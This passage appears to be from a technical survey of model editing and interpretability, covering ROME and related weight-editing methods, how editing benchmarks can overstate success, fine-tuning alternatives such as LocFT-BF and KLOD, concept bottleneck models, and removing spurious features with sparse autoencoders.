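The two groups' results are compatible. Meng and colleagues averaged over many facts and found that tracing pointed to the middle layers and editing worked best there. Hase and colleagues showed that the trace of a particular fact barely helps predict the best layer for editing it. They still credit tracing with showing that the last token of the subject's name is important, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens.

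Later work mostly supports this reading. In one example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing and editing in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation across layers between tracing and editing results was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other, where edits also worked well in layers with weak traces. Two other ways of locating facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so a faulty tracing method probably didn't cause the difference.

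*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) fine-tuned models on people's corrections of AI agents, training either all layers or only those that tracing-style experiments had identified. In one model, training only the identified layers reduced the number of trainable parameters from 15 million to 3.3 million. Results varied across five model families. The researchers wrote down two rules for predicting when the smaller edit would perform better, but both failed on new families.

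*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) concludes that Hase and colleagues' findings make the resource-intensive locating step hard to justify. An editor can instead try several layers and measure the results. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) combines the two approaches for Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. It used tracing to look for a range of layers, compared eight candidate ranges by making the same 1,000 edits in each, and then chose layers 3 to 10.

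A better reason to prefer feed-forward layers to attention is that, according to *Through the Looking Glass*, attention's output at a token mixes information from other tokens, so an association stored there can't be kept local.

### What the person supplies and cannot inspect

To use ROME, a person writes a sentence that the model should treat as true, marking its subject and its new ending. For example, a pharmacist could write that the recommended first treatment for some disease is a particular drug. Writing the sentence takes no knowledge of machine learning, and a colleague can check it before anyone applies the edit. But the format suits single facts about a named subject. Meng and colleagues didn't test logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, and a statistical pattern like the effect of asthma on the risk of death would be hard to express this way.

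The program sets everything else. The pharmacist can't tell from v* whether it changes only the recommended drug or also the model's account of the disease, because the individual numbers in v* have no readable meaning. GAM Changer can show which patients in a sample fall in the edited bins, but there is no complete list of the sentences that an edited weight matrix affects. A specialist could calculate the spill fraction for any sentence the pharmacist thinks of, but this wouldn't show how the edit affects the model's answer.

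The sentence stating the new fact also doesn't specify what follows from it. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the edited model wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine, a claim nobody had supplied. They warn that even after a successful edit, a model will make up plausible new statements that are likely to be false.

Specialists can see some traces of an edit. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones shows which matrix ROME changed. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the rank-one form of the change can help identify the edited layer, and how the edited matrix can reveal the type of fact that was edited, such as a person's profession. This could help an auditor who suspects an undisclosed edit. To find out what else the edit changed, the pharmacist has to question the edited model, and will notice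 only the errors that appear in its answers.

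## Checking a weight edit and comparing it with fine-tuning

The quality of a check on an edited model depends on the questions used, and researchers take most of theirs from two datasets, CounterFact and zsRE. CounterFact is Meng and colleagues' test set of false facts. zsRE began as a set of questions for extracting facts from text. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers adapted zsRE by replacing the true answers with false ones, so that no model would know them beforehand.

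### One fact, six questions

One CounterFact entry changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this entry as its running example. The first three rows below are the standard tests, and the last three are questions those tests leave out.

| Test | Question for the edited model | Right answer |
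|---|---|---|
| Success | The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is … | English |
| Rephrasing | The same sentence in other words or after unrelated text | English |
| Neighbouring fact | The mother language of another French actor is … | French |
| Negation | The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not … | Anything but English |
| True or false | The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English. | True |
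| Consequence | Did Darrieux need English lessons to act in an American film? | No |

Tests of success and rephrasing measure an edit's reach, and tests of neighbouring facts measure its locality. The two datasets differ in how hard they make these tests. CounterFact's rephrasings often only put irrelevant text in front of the sentence, whereas zsRE's reword the question. CounterFact's locality questions are about similar subjects, but a typical zsRE one is unrelated to the edit, such as when a London clock tower was built, so an edit can look local on zsRE and still disturb neighbouring facts.

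The usual CounterFact score is also lenient, because it counts an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one. A model that gives the new answer, English, a probability of 3% and the old answer, French, 2% passes, although it would most likely write something else.

### Scores that depend on the answer key

On zsRE, the usual score is the share of the answer's tokens that the model gets right. The test uses teacher forcing, which means the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. The test also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer. Suppose an answer has four tokens, and the model gets each one right 90% of the time when the earlier ones are right. Its score is 90%, but a user, who can't supply the correct tokens, gets a fully correct answer only 0.9⁴ of the time, or about 66%.

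Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much the scoring method matters. They built a collection called QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three ordinary question-answering datasets, and used edits to insert the true answers to questions that a model had got wrong. They tested six methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, starting from a fresh copy of the model for every edit. With the usual scoring, the average success rate was about 96%. When the models wrote their own answers after an ordinary instruction and another language model judged them, success fell to 39% on QAEdit, 44% on zsRE and 56% on CounterFact. Because success also fell sharply on the two older datasets, zsRE and CounterFact, most of the drop comes from the change in scoring rather than from QAEdit's harder questions.

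The researchers also changed the conditions one at a time, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 of the questions. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a fine-tuning method that trains part of one layer on the new answer.

| Success rate | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| An instruction comes before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
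| The model continues from its own tokens | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| Only a fully correct answer counts | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| The model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

The last change lowered the scores of ROME, MEMIT and FT-M by about 17 to 23 percentage points each. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept writing. One kept repeating the name of the physicist Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, and another added wrong information to a correct date. This part of the loss looks repairable, because editing programs had left out the marker for the end of an answer, and Yang, Tang and colleagues later added it for every method they tested. GRACE's problem is more basic, since an instruction before the question was apparently enough to keep the input from matching its stored key.

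So the 39% is a fair estimate of what a user would have got from these programs in early 2025, but the edit itself worked more often than that.

### Negated and true-or-false questions

Liu and colleagues tested nine methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 and then had the models complete plain and negated sentences. On CounterFact, Llama edited with MEMIT completed the plain sentences with the new answer 98.2% of the time, but it also completed the negated ones with that answer 69.4% of the time. For example, after an edit changing Danielle Darrieux's mother language to English, the model could write that her mother language is not English. On zsRE the two figures were 95.5% and 87.0%. When the edit itself used a negated sentence, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", the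 model completed the plain sentence with the rejected answer in 81.5% of cases.

They compare this to adversarial attacks, in which someone alters a picture of a panda so slightly that people still see a panda but an image classifier labels it a gibbon. In their view, editing methods find a similar shortcut from the name "Darrieux" to the word "English" without teaching the model the fact.

Another, simpler explanation is that the plain and negated sentences produce the same key at the end of the subject's name, as the sentences about the Space Needle's location and height do, so both get the same new value. Only the processing of later tokens can take the "not" into account, and the edit doesn't make that more likely.

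The results are less uniform than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that every method collapses on all four datasets. On their WikiCounterfact data, Llama completed negated sentences with the new answer only 4% to 8% of the time, compared with 65% to 78% for plain ones. Liu and colleagues also give no results for unedited models. If an unedited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", the weakness existed before the edit.

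In their second test, the researchers asked each model whether the edited statement was true. After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Llama labeled the new statement true in 64.6% of cases and Qwen in only 37.3%, although both completed the sentence correctly more than 93% of the time. These percentages are probably a little low, because the researchers excluded statements that a model had labeled true both before and after the edit but kept those that went from true to false. Even so, the gap between the completion and true-or-false results is too large for a pharmacist to ignore. Users may well ask whether a certain drug is the first treatment for a disease rather than which drug is, and an edit can succeed on one question but fail on the other.

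### Consequences of the changed fact

If a company gets a new chief executive, the answer to "Who runs the firm that makes this phone?" may change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues studied such ripple effects in 2024. Ren and colleagues tested them with questions that use another name for the subject, reverse the relation or require a further step of reasoning. The models answered freely, and Ren and colleagues used a large language model as a judge, whose verdicts agreed with human judgement in 96% of 250 checked cases.

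The table shows their results for single zsRE edits. AdaLoRA is a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices. SCR (Selective Contextual Reasoning) is a retrieval system that, like LightEdit, adds stored corrections to the prompt.

| Correct answers | New fact | Rephrased | Consequences | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-13B**, unedited | 3.0% | 3.6% | 4.7% | 12.6% |
| ROME | 57.4% | 51.9% | 7.7% | 5.6% |
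| AdaLoRA | 58.8% | 52.5% | 10.7% | 11.5% |
| SCR | 70.4% | 70.1% | 47.8% | 18.5% |
| **Qwen3-14B**, unedited | 2.2% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 68.5% | 45.4% | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| AdaLoRA | 22.8% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 12.0% |
| SCR | 49.3% | 58.4% | 34.7% | 11.6% |

After a ROME edit, the models correctly answered fewer than 8% of questions about the consequences of the new fact, even though they usually gave the new fact itself correctly. Putting the fact in the prompt helped far more, but the models still got more than half of these questions wrong.

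SCR scored higher than weight editing on average across the four tests, but not on every test. On Qwen3-14B, ROME was almost 20 points better at producing the new fact.

The last column needs careful interpretation because even unedited models answered few of these questions correctly. ROME roughly halved that small share, but Yang, Sun and colleagues found only minor side effects from single edits. The choice of questions could explain the difference, since an edit is most likely to damage other facts about the same subject, but neither study shows whether it does.

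Corrections that consist of several linked facts are harder still. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, someone founds a company in Bergen and appoints its chief executive. For the weight-editing methods, they had GPT-4o split each event into separate facts. After edits for a single event, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly answered 17% of the questions about it with ROME and 44% with SCR. Many specialists' corrections are more like these events than like a single fact such as Darrieux's mother tongue. A revised treatment guideline, for example, may change the drug, the dose and the patients who should receive it.

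### The argument that local edits cannot stay local

Ren and colleagues also offer a theory of why small edits do wide damage. It builds on the uneven variation of the hidden vectors described earlier. For each direction k, they compare the shift caused by the edit with the normal variation:

R_k = |c_k| / (σ_k/√n)

Here c_k is the size of the shift in direction k, and σ_k/√n is the typical variation in that direction among n sample texts before the edit. A shift of 0.01 in a direction that normally varies by 0.001 gives an R_k of 10, and later layers then receive vectors unlike any they saw in training.

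The theory rests on three assumptions:

- the variation really is this uneven
- each edit is small enough for a linear approximation to describe its effect
- the directions themselves stay roughly the same while the edit takes effect

The researchers support the first with measurements from several models. They treat the third as an idealisation, and they call the whole theory a hypothesis that evidence could refute.

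Their own measurements make the theory hard to judge. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single edit by ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit exceeded the normal variation in at least 4,093 of 4,096 directions in every layer listed. If that indicated serious damage, the model should have stopped working at once, but MEMIT's edits still succeeded about 71% of the time after 500 edits.

The average R_k in layer 5 was also about 339 for all three methods, although they calculate different changes. Nearly all of that average comes from one direction, where R_k was about 1.4 million. The normal variation in that direction was about 57 million times smaller than in the strongest direction, a difference too large for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to resolve. Unless the researchers used higher precision, that direction may be mostly rounding error.

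The figures for the third assumption are just as odd. On a scale where 1 means unchanged, the alignment of the 2,000 strongest directions with the originals was 0.003 after one AlphaEdit edit, 0.940 after two and 0.002 after four. Real drift would be unlikely to reverse like this.

Ren and colleagues found that ROME and MEMIT performed worse when R_k was larger. However, they measured this as edits accumulated, so the distortion and the damage could both have increased simply because there were more edits. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that edited models fail on the consequences of an edit.

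### Fine-tuning, run properly

For years, editing papers used fine-tuning as a baseline that every new method could beat, but Yang, Tang and colleagues argue that researchers had been running it badly. FT-L, one of the two fine-tuning methods in Ren and colleagues' comparison, trains the model only on the last token of the new answer, so the model seldom learns the rest of the answer.

Many editing studies also trained on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved on to the next and never returned, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole list several times in mixed batches. Yang, Tang and colleagues changed only the order, still training on one fact per step, and made 1,000 zsRE edits to each model. FT-M's success rate rose from 75.3% to 99.7% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 41.1% to 100% on Mistral-7B. AdaLoRA's rose from 3.8% to 90.5%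 on the Llama model. Larger batches then reduced the loss of general ability, especially for FT-M, but somewhat lowered success on rephrased questions.

They also tested where to train, trying five parts of each of Llama's 32 layers, 160 places in all. Nearly all could store the new facts, which fits Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing a fact is a poor guide to where to edit it. The choice of place did affect how much general ability the model lost, and training W_out in a later layer usually did little harm. The researchers call the resulting method LocFT-BF, for localized fine-tuning with a breadth-first order.

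They compared it with six editing methods on 3,000 facts and let the models write their own answers. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on zsRE. General ability is the average score on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, translation and similar tasks.

| | New fact | Rephrased | General ability | Seconds per fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | – | 57.3 | – |
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7 | 9.9 |
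| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7 | 12.3 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0 | 0.27 |

On CounterFact, AlphaEdit came closer to LocFT-BF in success rate (94.3% against 99.7%) and did better on rephrased sentences (39.9% against 33.2%). AlphaEdit's program trains on sentences with random text in front, which is how CounterFact rephrases them. When the researchers trained LocFT-BF on the same kind of sentences, its score on rephrased sentences rose to 50.9%.

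The comparison favours fine-tuning in that LocFT-BF went through all 3,000 facts several times, while the editing methods received them in a sequence of batches. Repeated passes over a full list suit an organisation with many corrections better than someone with one urgent correction. For a new fact, Yang, Tang and colleagues recommend adding it to the list and fine-tuning again, or waiting until there is a small batch. At 0.27 seconds per fact, a full run over 3,000 facts takes about 13 minutes, whereas AlphaEdit needs about 12 seconds for one new fact.

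The researchers also chose the training location partly using zsRE, which gave LocFT-BF a small advantage on that dataset. Still, the choice seems to carry over to larger models, where they used the corresponding layer without a new search. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned 100,000 zsRE facts with 99.8% success. It answered 57.6% of the rephrased questions correctly, and its general ability score fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

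Training every weight in the model taught it the new facts and their rephrasings even better than LocFT-BF did, but severely damaged its general ability. The good overall results therefore depend on restricting which weights can change.

### Neighbouring facts and KLOD

Yang, Tang and colleagues measured general ability instead of locality because they considered it more rigorous. But a model can keep its scores in mathematics and translation and still say that every French actor grew up speaking English. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) checked for this kind of error with 3,000 CounterFact edits. UltraEdit, one of the methods they compared, calculates weight changes directly with simple linear algebra.

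| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | New fact | Rephrased | Locality | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.9% | 1.2% | 100% | 62.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3% | 59.4% | 15.8% | 25.5 |
| UltraEdit | 35.9% | 18.8% | 6.4% | 60.8 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8% | 55.8% | 1.9% | 41.9 |
| KLOD | 99.7% | 47.4% | 44.8% | 60.8 |

Locality here is the share of predictions that the edits left unchanged. LocFT-BF changed nearly all of them. KLOD preserved seven times as many as UltraEdit, although general ability was the same with both methods, so tests of general ability can't replace tests of locality. LocFT-BF also lost about 20 points of general ability here, whereas Yang, Tang and colleagues found almost no loss with the same model, dataset and number of edits.

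KLOD is a form of fine-tuning that trains the same weights as LocFT-BF with a different objective. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps pushing the probability of the new answer towards 100%, and its objective places no constraint on what happens to the other possible answers. KLOD stops pushing once each token of the new answer reaches a set probability, which was 85% in the main tests. It also penalises changes in the relative probabilities of all the other tokens and any change in the model's predictions while it processes the question.

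Suppose the unedited model gives French 80%, German 10%, English 5% and Italian 5% as Darrieux's mother language. The push towards English depends on its log-odds, which start at ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94. The target is ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, and the push ends when the log-odds get there. If the proportions among the other three languages stay exactly the same, they share the remaining 15%:

| | Before | After |
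|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | 85% |
| French | 80% | 12.6% |
| German | 10% | 1.6% |
| Italian | 5% | 0.8% |

The old answer therefore remains the second most likely. A program that always writes the most likely token will answer "English", but one that samples tokens according to their probabilities would still answer "French" about one time in eight. That would be far too often for a corrected drug recommendation, so the editor should set a higher threshold there. Jeong and colleagues show that the choice of threshold also involves a tradeoff between locality and success on rephrased questions.

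KLOD's advantage varies. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it beat LocFT-BF on rephrased CounterFact sentences (68.1% against 55.2%) and locality (29.5% against 8.1%). On zsRE, which has easier locality questions, it raised Llama's locality from 51.2% to 86.5%. These figures rely on teacher forcing, so the success rates may be too high. After 3,000 edits, KLOD changed more than half of the CounterFact predictions that it should have left unchanged. KLOD has the best locality in this comparison, but it falls far short of the exact locality of an edited bar in an additive model.

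Results for the same method can also differ widely between studies. Liu and colleagues measured AlphaEdit's success on zsRE with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 82.4%, Jeong and colleagues at 42.8%, and Yang, Tang and colleagues at 2.7%. The studies differed in the number of edits, the batches and the scoring. Anyone choosing a method should therefore test it on the model they plan to correct, with their own settings, before trusting a published ranking.

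### Retrieval and retraining

The table compares the four ways of correcting a fact by what they need and what they put at risk.

| | Data needed | Computing cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight editing | One sentence per fact and a large text sample for preparation | Seconds per fact | The model doesn't apply the fact to negations or consequences |
| Fine-tuning | A question and answer per fact, plus all earlier corrections | Minutes for thousands of facts | Neighbouring facts change |
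| Retrieval | The text of each fact | Very little per fact, but slower answers | The search misses the fact or finds the wrong one |
| Retraining | Corrected training data | Hundreds of thousands of GPU hours | Old statements remain in the data |

Retrieval gives the best results on consequences, but it has side effects. In one test, Ren and colleagues stored a full set of corrections for Llama-2-7B-Chat, and its accuracy on other facts fell from 29.7% to 11.6%. Retrieval also slows down every answer, while an edited or fine-tuned model runs as fast as before. Retrieval suits a hospital that runs its own question-answering system better than a developer who distributes only the model's weights.

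None of these studies compares an edit with retraining a language model from scratch, because retraining takes so much computation. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 18 trillion tokens, according to Yang, Tang and colleagues. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, that training took about 8 × 10²³ operations, or roughly half a million hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip. Fine-tuning the same model on 3,000 zsRE facts took about 25 minutes.

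Retraining wouldn't necessarily correct the fact either. If thousands of web pages recommend the old drug and a few recommend the new one, the retrained model will probably relearn the old recommendation, just as retraining on the pneumonia records would bring back the asthma pattern. Someone has to find and change those pages first. Retraining makes more sense when a developer is building a new model anyway, or when the fault affects so much of the data that nobody could list every wrong fact.

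### Medical facts and current models

Yang, Tang and colleagues also tried 930 medical corrections from an existing benchmark. LocFT-BF succeeded on about 98% of them with each of three models, while UltraEdit succeeded on 45% to 71%. With LocFT-BF, general ability rose slightly on one model and fell by less than 4 points on the others. But the benchmark has no rephrased questions, and the researchers didn't test neighbouring medical facts. A model could pass by repeating the new answer to the exact question and still give the old advice when a doctor describes a patient.

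None of the studies asked a physician or lawyer to supply a correction and then judge the edited model, and none tested legal facts separately. A useful trial would have a specialist write the correction, along with questions whose answers should change and questions whose answers shouldn't. For a new first-line drug, these might include questions about patients who can't take it, questions about related diseases with a different treatment, and questions that mention the old drug by its brand name. The specialist should write the questions before seeing the edited model's answers, since it is easy to stop testing after a few good answers.

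Most of the results come from Llama, Mistral and Qwen models released in 2023 and 2024, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The lessons about scoring should apply to any model, because teacher forcing supplies part of the answer whatever the model's size. The success rates are less likely to apply to newer models, many of which reason at length before they answer. Ren and colleagues tested one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Single ROME edits succeeded 36% of the time on it, compared with 80% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and AlphaEdit succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 83%. The edited model would often start with the new fact and then reason its way back to the old one. SCR, which put the new fact in the prompt, succeeded 85% of the time.

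## Editing named concepts inside a neural network

An expert can correct the asthma bar in an additive model because the bar has a name and a visible value, but nobody can interpret the numbers that a weight edit changes in a language model. Several research groups have tried to make neural networks more like the additive model by working with concepts, meaning things people have a word for, such as snow, a bone spur or gender.

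### Treating snow as road

In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) edited an image classifier to help it recognise vehicles on snowy roads. The classifier sorts photos into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. They took one photo of a police van, marked the road and covered that area with snow texture. The edit was meant to make the network respond to the snowy road as it did to the original one.

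The method treats a layer as a store of keys and values, as ROME does. The program runs the snowy photo through the network and records the layer's input at each position in the image, which gives the keys k\*. It then runs the original photo and records the layer's output at the same positions, which gives the values v\*. The new weights W′ come from

minimise Σ‖v\* − f(k\*; W′)‖, subject to W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ

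Here f is the layer's calculation, d is the main direction that the keys share, and C summarises the keys from other images. The program adjusts only the column Λ. No direct formula gives Λ because f includes a nonlinear function, so the program searches for Λ in 20,000 small steps. An edit takes a little over a minute.

The test set contained about 20 real photos for each of six categories, such as fire trucks and school buses in snow, and nine photos of traffic lights. The edit used only one example, a photo of a police van, but reduced errors in several categories. Fine-tuning on the same photo did not help. The researchers also checked the 246 ImageNet test photos that contain snow. Accuracy on them fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, which is three more errors. They warn against such an edit when snow is essential for recognising some category, which the editor has to judge.

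They also edited CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Sticking a paper label reading "iPod" on a teapot or a mug made CLIP classify the object as an iPod. Again using one example, they edited the model to map the written word to a blank patch, which corrected every such error in photos of six household objects. Fine-tuning several layers corrected most of the errors, but the model then linked the word "iPod" with teapots, the object in the training photo, and became worse at recognising real iPods.

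The difference probably comes partly from the methods' different targets. Fine-tuning uses the label "teapot", so any change that makes that answer more likely will do. The edit's target is instead the layer's own response to the same teapot without the word, which is just as useful for a mug.

In a larger test, the researchers used software to redraw parts of existing photos, for example turning ordinary wheels into wooden ones. With three examples from one category, editing often reduced errors in other categories by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning corrected errors in the category used for training, but in other categories it usually caused more errors than it fixed. Both methods benefited somewhat because the researchers used 30% of the redrawn photos to choose the layer and other settings.

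Editing worked better when the program matched the layer's output over the whole photo than when it matched only the marked area, so the snow and iPod edits also used whole photos. This makes it harder to say that the edit changes a concept. The name "snow" describes the person's example, but the new weights have no label, and the edit could also affect how the network responds to sand or pale concrete.

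### A layer of named concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built the names into the network. One part, g, predicts a list of concepts from the image, and another part, f, predicts the answer from those concepts alone:

ŷ = f(g(x))

Training requires images that people have already labelled with the concepts. One of the two datasets had 36,369 records of knee x-rays, labelled with ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The model graded the severity of arthritis in these x-rays from 0 to 3. The other dataset had 11,788 photos of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour.

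The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. On x-rays, the best bottleneck models had a root mean square error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On birds, the best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of photos, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can enter the right value and f recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concept values with the recorded ones. Replacing two concepts per x-ray reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

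Such a correction doesn't affect the next patient. To change how much a concept counts for everyone, the editor has to change f. Take an invented model in which f is a simple sum:

severity = 0.3 + 0.8 × spur + 1.0 × narrowing

Patient A has predicted values of 0.9 for a spur and 0.5 for narrowing, and patient B has 0.2 and 0.5.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.52 | 0.96 |
| A's spur corrected to 0 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
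| Weight for spurs lowered from 0.8 to 0.4 | 1.16 | 0.88 |

Changing the weight resembles editing a shape function. It is possible in the bird model, where f is a single linear layer with 22,400 weights, one for each pair of attribute and species. In the x-ray model, f is a small network with no single weight for bone spurs. Koh and colleagues also tried a linear f for x-rays. It was about as accurate as the small network before any corrections, but correcting concepts helped it less, and they could not explain why. They tested corrections to single cases but did not test changing the weights.

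### When the person is wrong or unsure

Koh and colleagues assumed that every correction was right. The people who labelled the bird attributes often disagreed, so the researchers gave all birds of a species the majority label and later used the same labels as corrections. They call the bird results optimistic for that reason. The x-ray results are more realistic because most of the recorded values come from a single radiologist rather than a panel, although no radiologist corrected the model during the experiment.

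The bird model got about 3.4% of attributes wrong, or roughly 4 out of 112. A birdwatcher who is wrong 5% of the time and replaces every prediction would leave 5 or 6 errors. Corrections help only where the person is more reliable than the model, so it makes sense to override only a few values.

A wrong correction can also cause a larger error than the model's own mistake. Suppose patient B has no bone spur. The model's estimate of 0.2 makes the severity 0.16 too high, but if a radiologist mistakenly enters 1, the severity becomes 0.8 too high.

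A radiologist who is 70% sure of a spur could enter 0.7. If f is a simple sum, this gives the average of the two possible predictions, weighted by their probabilities. If f is a network, the result may be different, particularly if f was trained only on 0s and 1s. It is safer to calculate both predictions and take their weighted average: 0.7 × f(spur) + 0.3 × f(no spur).

### Information that leaks past the names

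A concept's number can carry more than the concept. When g and f train together, the program minimises

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

With a small λ, the predicted concepts hardly have to match their names. Suppose g gives 0.6 for bone spurs in mild arthritis and 0.9 for the same spurs in severe arthritis. f can use this difference to give a more accurate answer, but a radiologist who correctly enters 1 for both patients removes the difference. Koh and colleagues saw this kind of effect on x-rays, where replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error when λ was 0.01.

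Training f separately on the true concepts avoids this. On x-rays, the model trained that way was slightly less accurate without corrections but the most accurate once all ten concepts were right. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead penalised the extra information and found that accuracy rose with every additional group of corrected concepts. Models that allow only a yes or no for each concept also leak little, but they started out less accurate and improved more slowly when only a few concepts were corrected. These corrections also used the true concept values.

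Some models allow this leak by design. If the list of concepts is incomplete, a developer can add a direct connection from the image to the answer. Setting the bone spur concept to zero may then have little effect, because the direct connection can still carry information about the spur, much as the inhaler prescription stood in for asthma.

Even a model without leaks may recognise a concept from the wrong features. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds, pairing each species with one type of background in training and another in testing. The bottleneck models misclassified about 48% of the birds, compared with 63% for the ordinary network, but they also got about 7% of the attributes wrong, twice the rate on the original photos. Their detectors for wing colour and beak shape had probably learned to rely partly on the background, and changing f would not fix that.

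### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

A concept bottleneck has to be in place before training. Koh and colleagues tried to recover the x-ray concepts from an ordinary network after it was trained by fitting a linear formula to its internal values. The typical error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck. Even an accurate formula would not have shown how to change one concept without changing others.

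Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, let the concepts emerge from the trained network and asked a person to name them afterwards. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to write each internal vector x as a sum of a few features from a large collection:

x = Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each feature has a fixed direction vᵢ and a strength fᵢ(x), which is zero for most inputs. The term b is constant, and ε(x) is whatever the features don't capture. The collections had 64 times as many features as the vector has numbers, but in Pythia-70M, a small language model, ε still accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation.

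Their editing method, SHIFT, removes features from a classifier. They trained a classifier on short biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it could do equally well by learning the profession or the gender. They estimated how much its accuracy depended on each feature by comparing its normal output with its output when that feature was set to zero, and found 67 influential features. For each one, they read the passages that activated it most and looked at the words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including one that promotes female-associated words in women's biographies, and set all 55 to zero. In an optional last step, they trained the classifier further on the same biographies.

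The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The two middle columns below follow from the published accuracies for profession and gender.

| Correct professions | All | Male professors, female nurses | Female professors, male nurses | Worst single group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 99.3% | 24.5% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 92.5% | 84.5% | 76.0% |
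| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 95.1% | 91.1% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 92.4% | 93.6% | 91.9% |

With further training, SHIFT matched the classifier trained on balanced data overall and came within three points of it for the worst group, without using a single biography of a female professor or a male nurse. If balanced data exist, training on them is simpler because nobody has to inspect features. SHIFT is more useful when the data contain no such cases, as with asthmatics treated at home. But it can only remove a signal, so it could stop a model from treating asthma as protective but couldn't estimate how much asthma raises the risk.

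The further training did not restore the classifier's reliance on gender, whereas refitting on the pneumonia records brought back the effect of asthma through the inhaler coefficient. This is probably because profession alone separates the male professors from the female nurses in the biographies, so once most of the gender features were gone, the classifier could improve little by using the traces that remained.

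To check their judgements, Marks and colleagues also removed the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced data. The overall accuracy was again 88.5%. (The published accuracy for the worst group in this check, 62.9%, doesn't fit the other figures, because it would put another group above 100%.)

The researchers judged the features themselves, which was easier than it would be in practice because they knew they had planted gender as the fault and the task had only two professions. Later studies mostly do without a human judge. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) applied SHIFT to the larger Gemma-2-2B and had a language model decide which features were interpretable. SHIFT's scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81, so the filter seems to have made only a modest difference. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting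 Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a faster way of finding the influential features that also selects fewer of them, so a person would have fewer to review.

### Does a single neuron have one meaning?

Sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train and only approximate the network. An editor wouldn't need them if the network's own hidden units, or neurons, were interpretable, but for years most researchers thought they weren't. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in an image model, Inception v1, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Marks and colleagues tried SHIFT with neurons and gave up because almost none were interpretable. Even when they used the balanced data to choose which 55 neurons to remove, the classifier reached only 75.5% accuracy.

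In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread this evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that both share. The essay estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model, have one main job when a neuron's positive and negative outputs are counted separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

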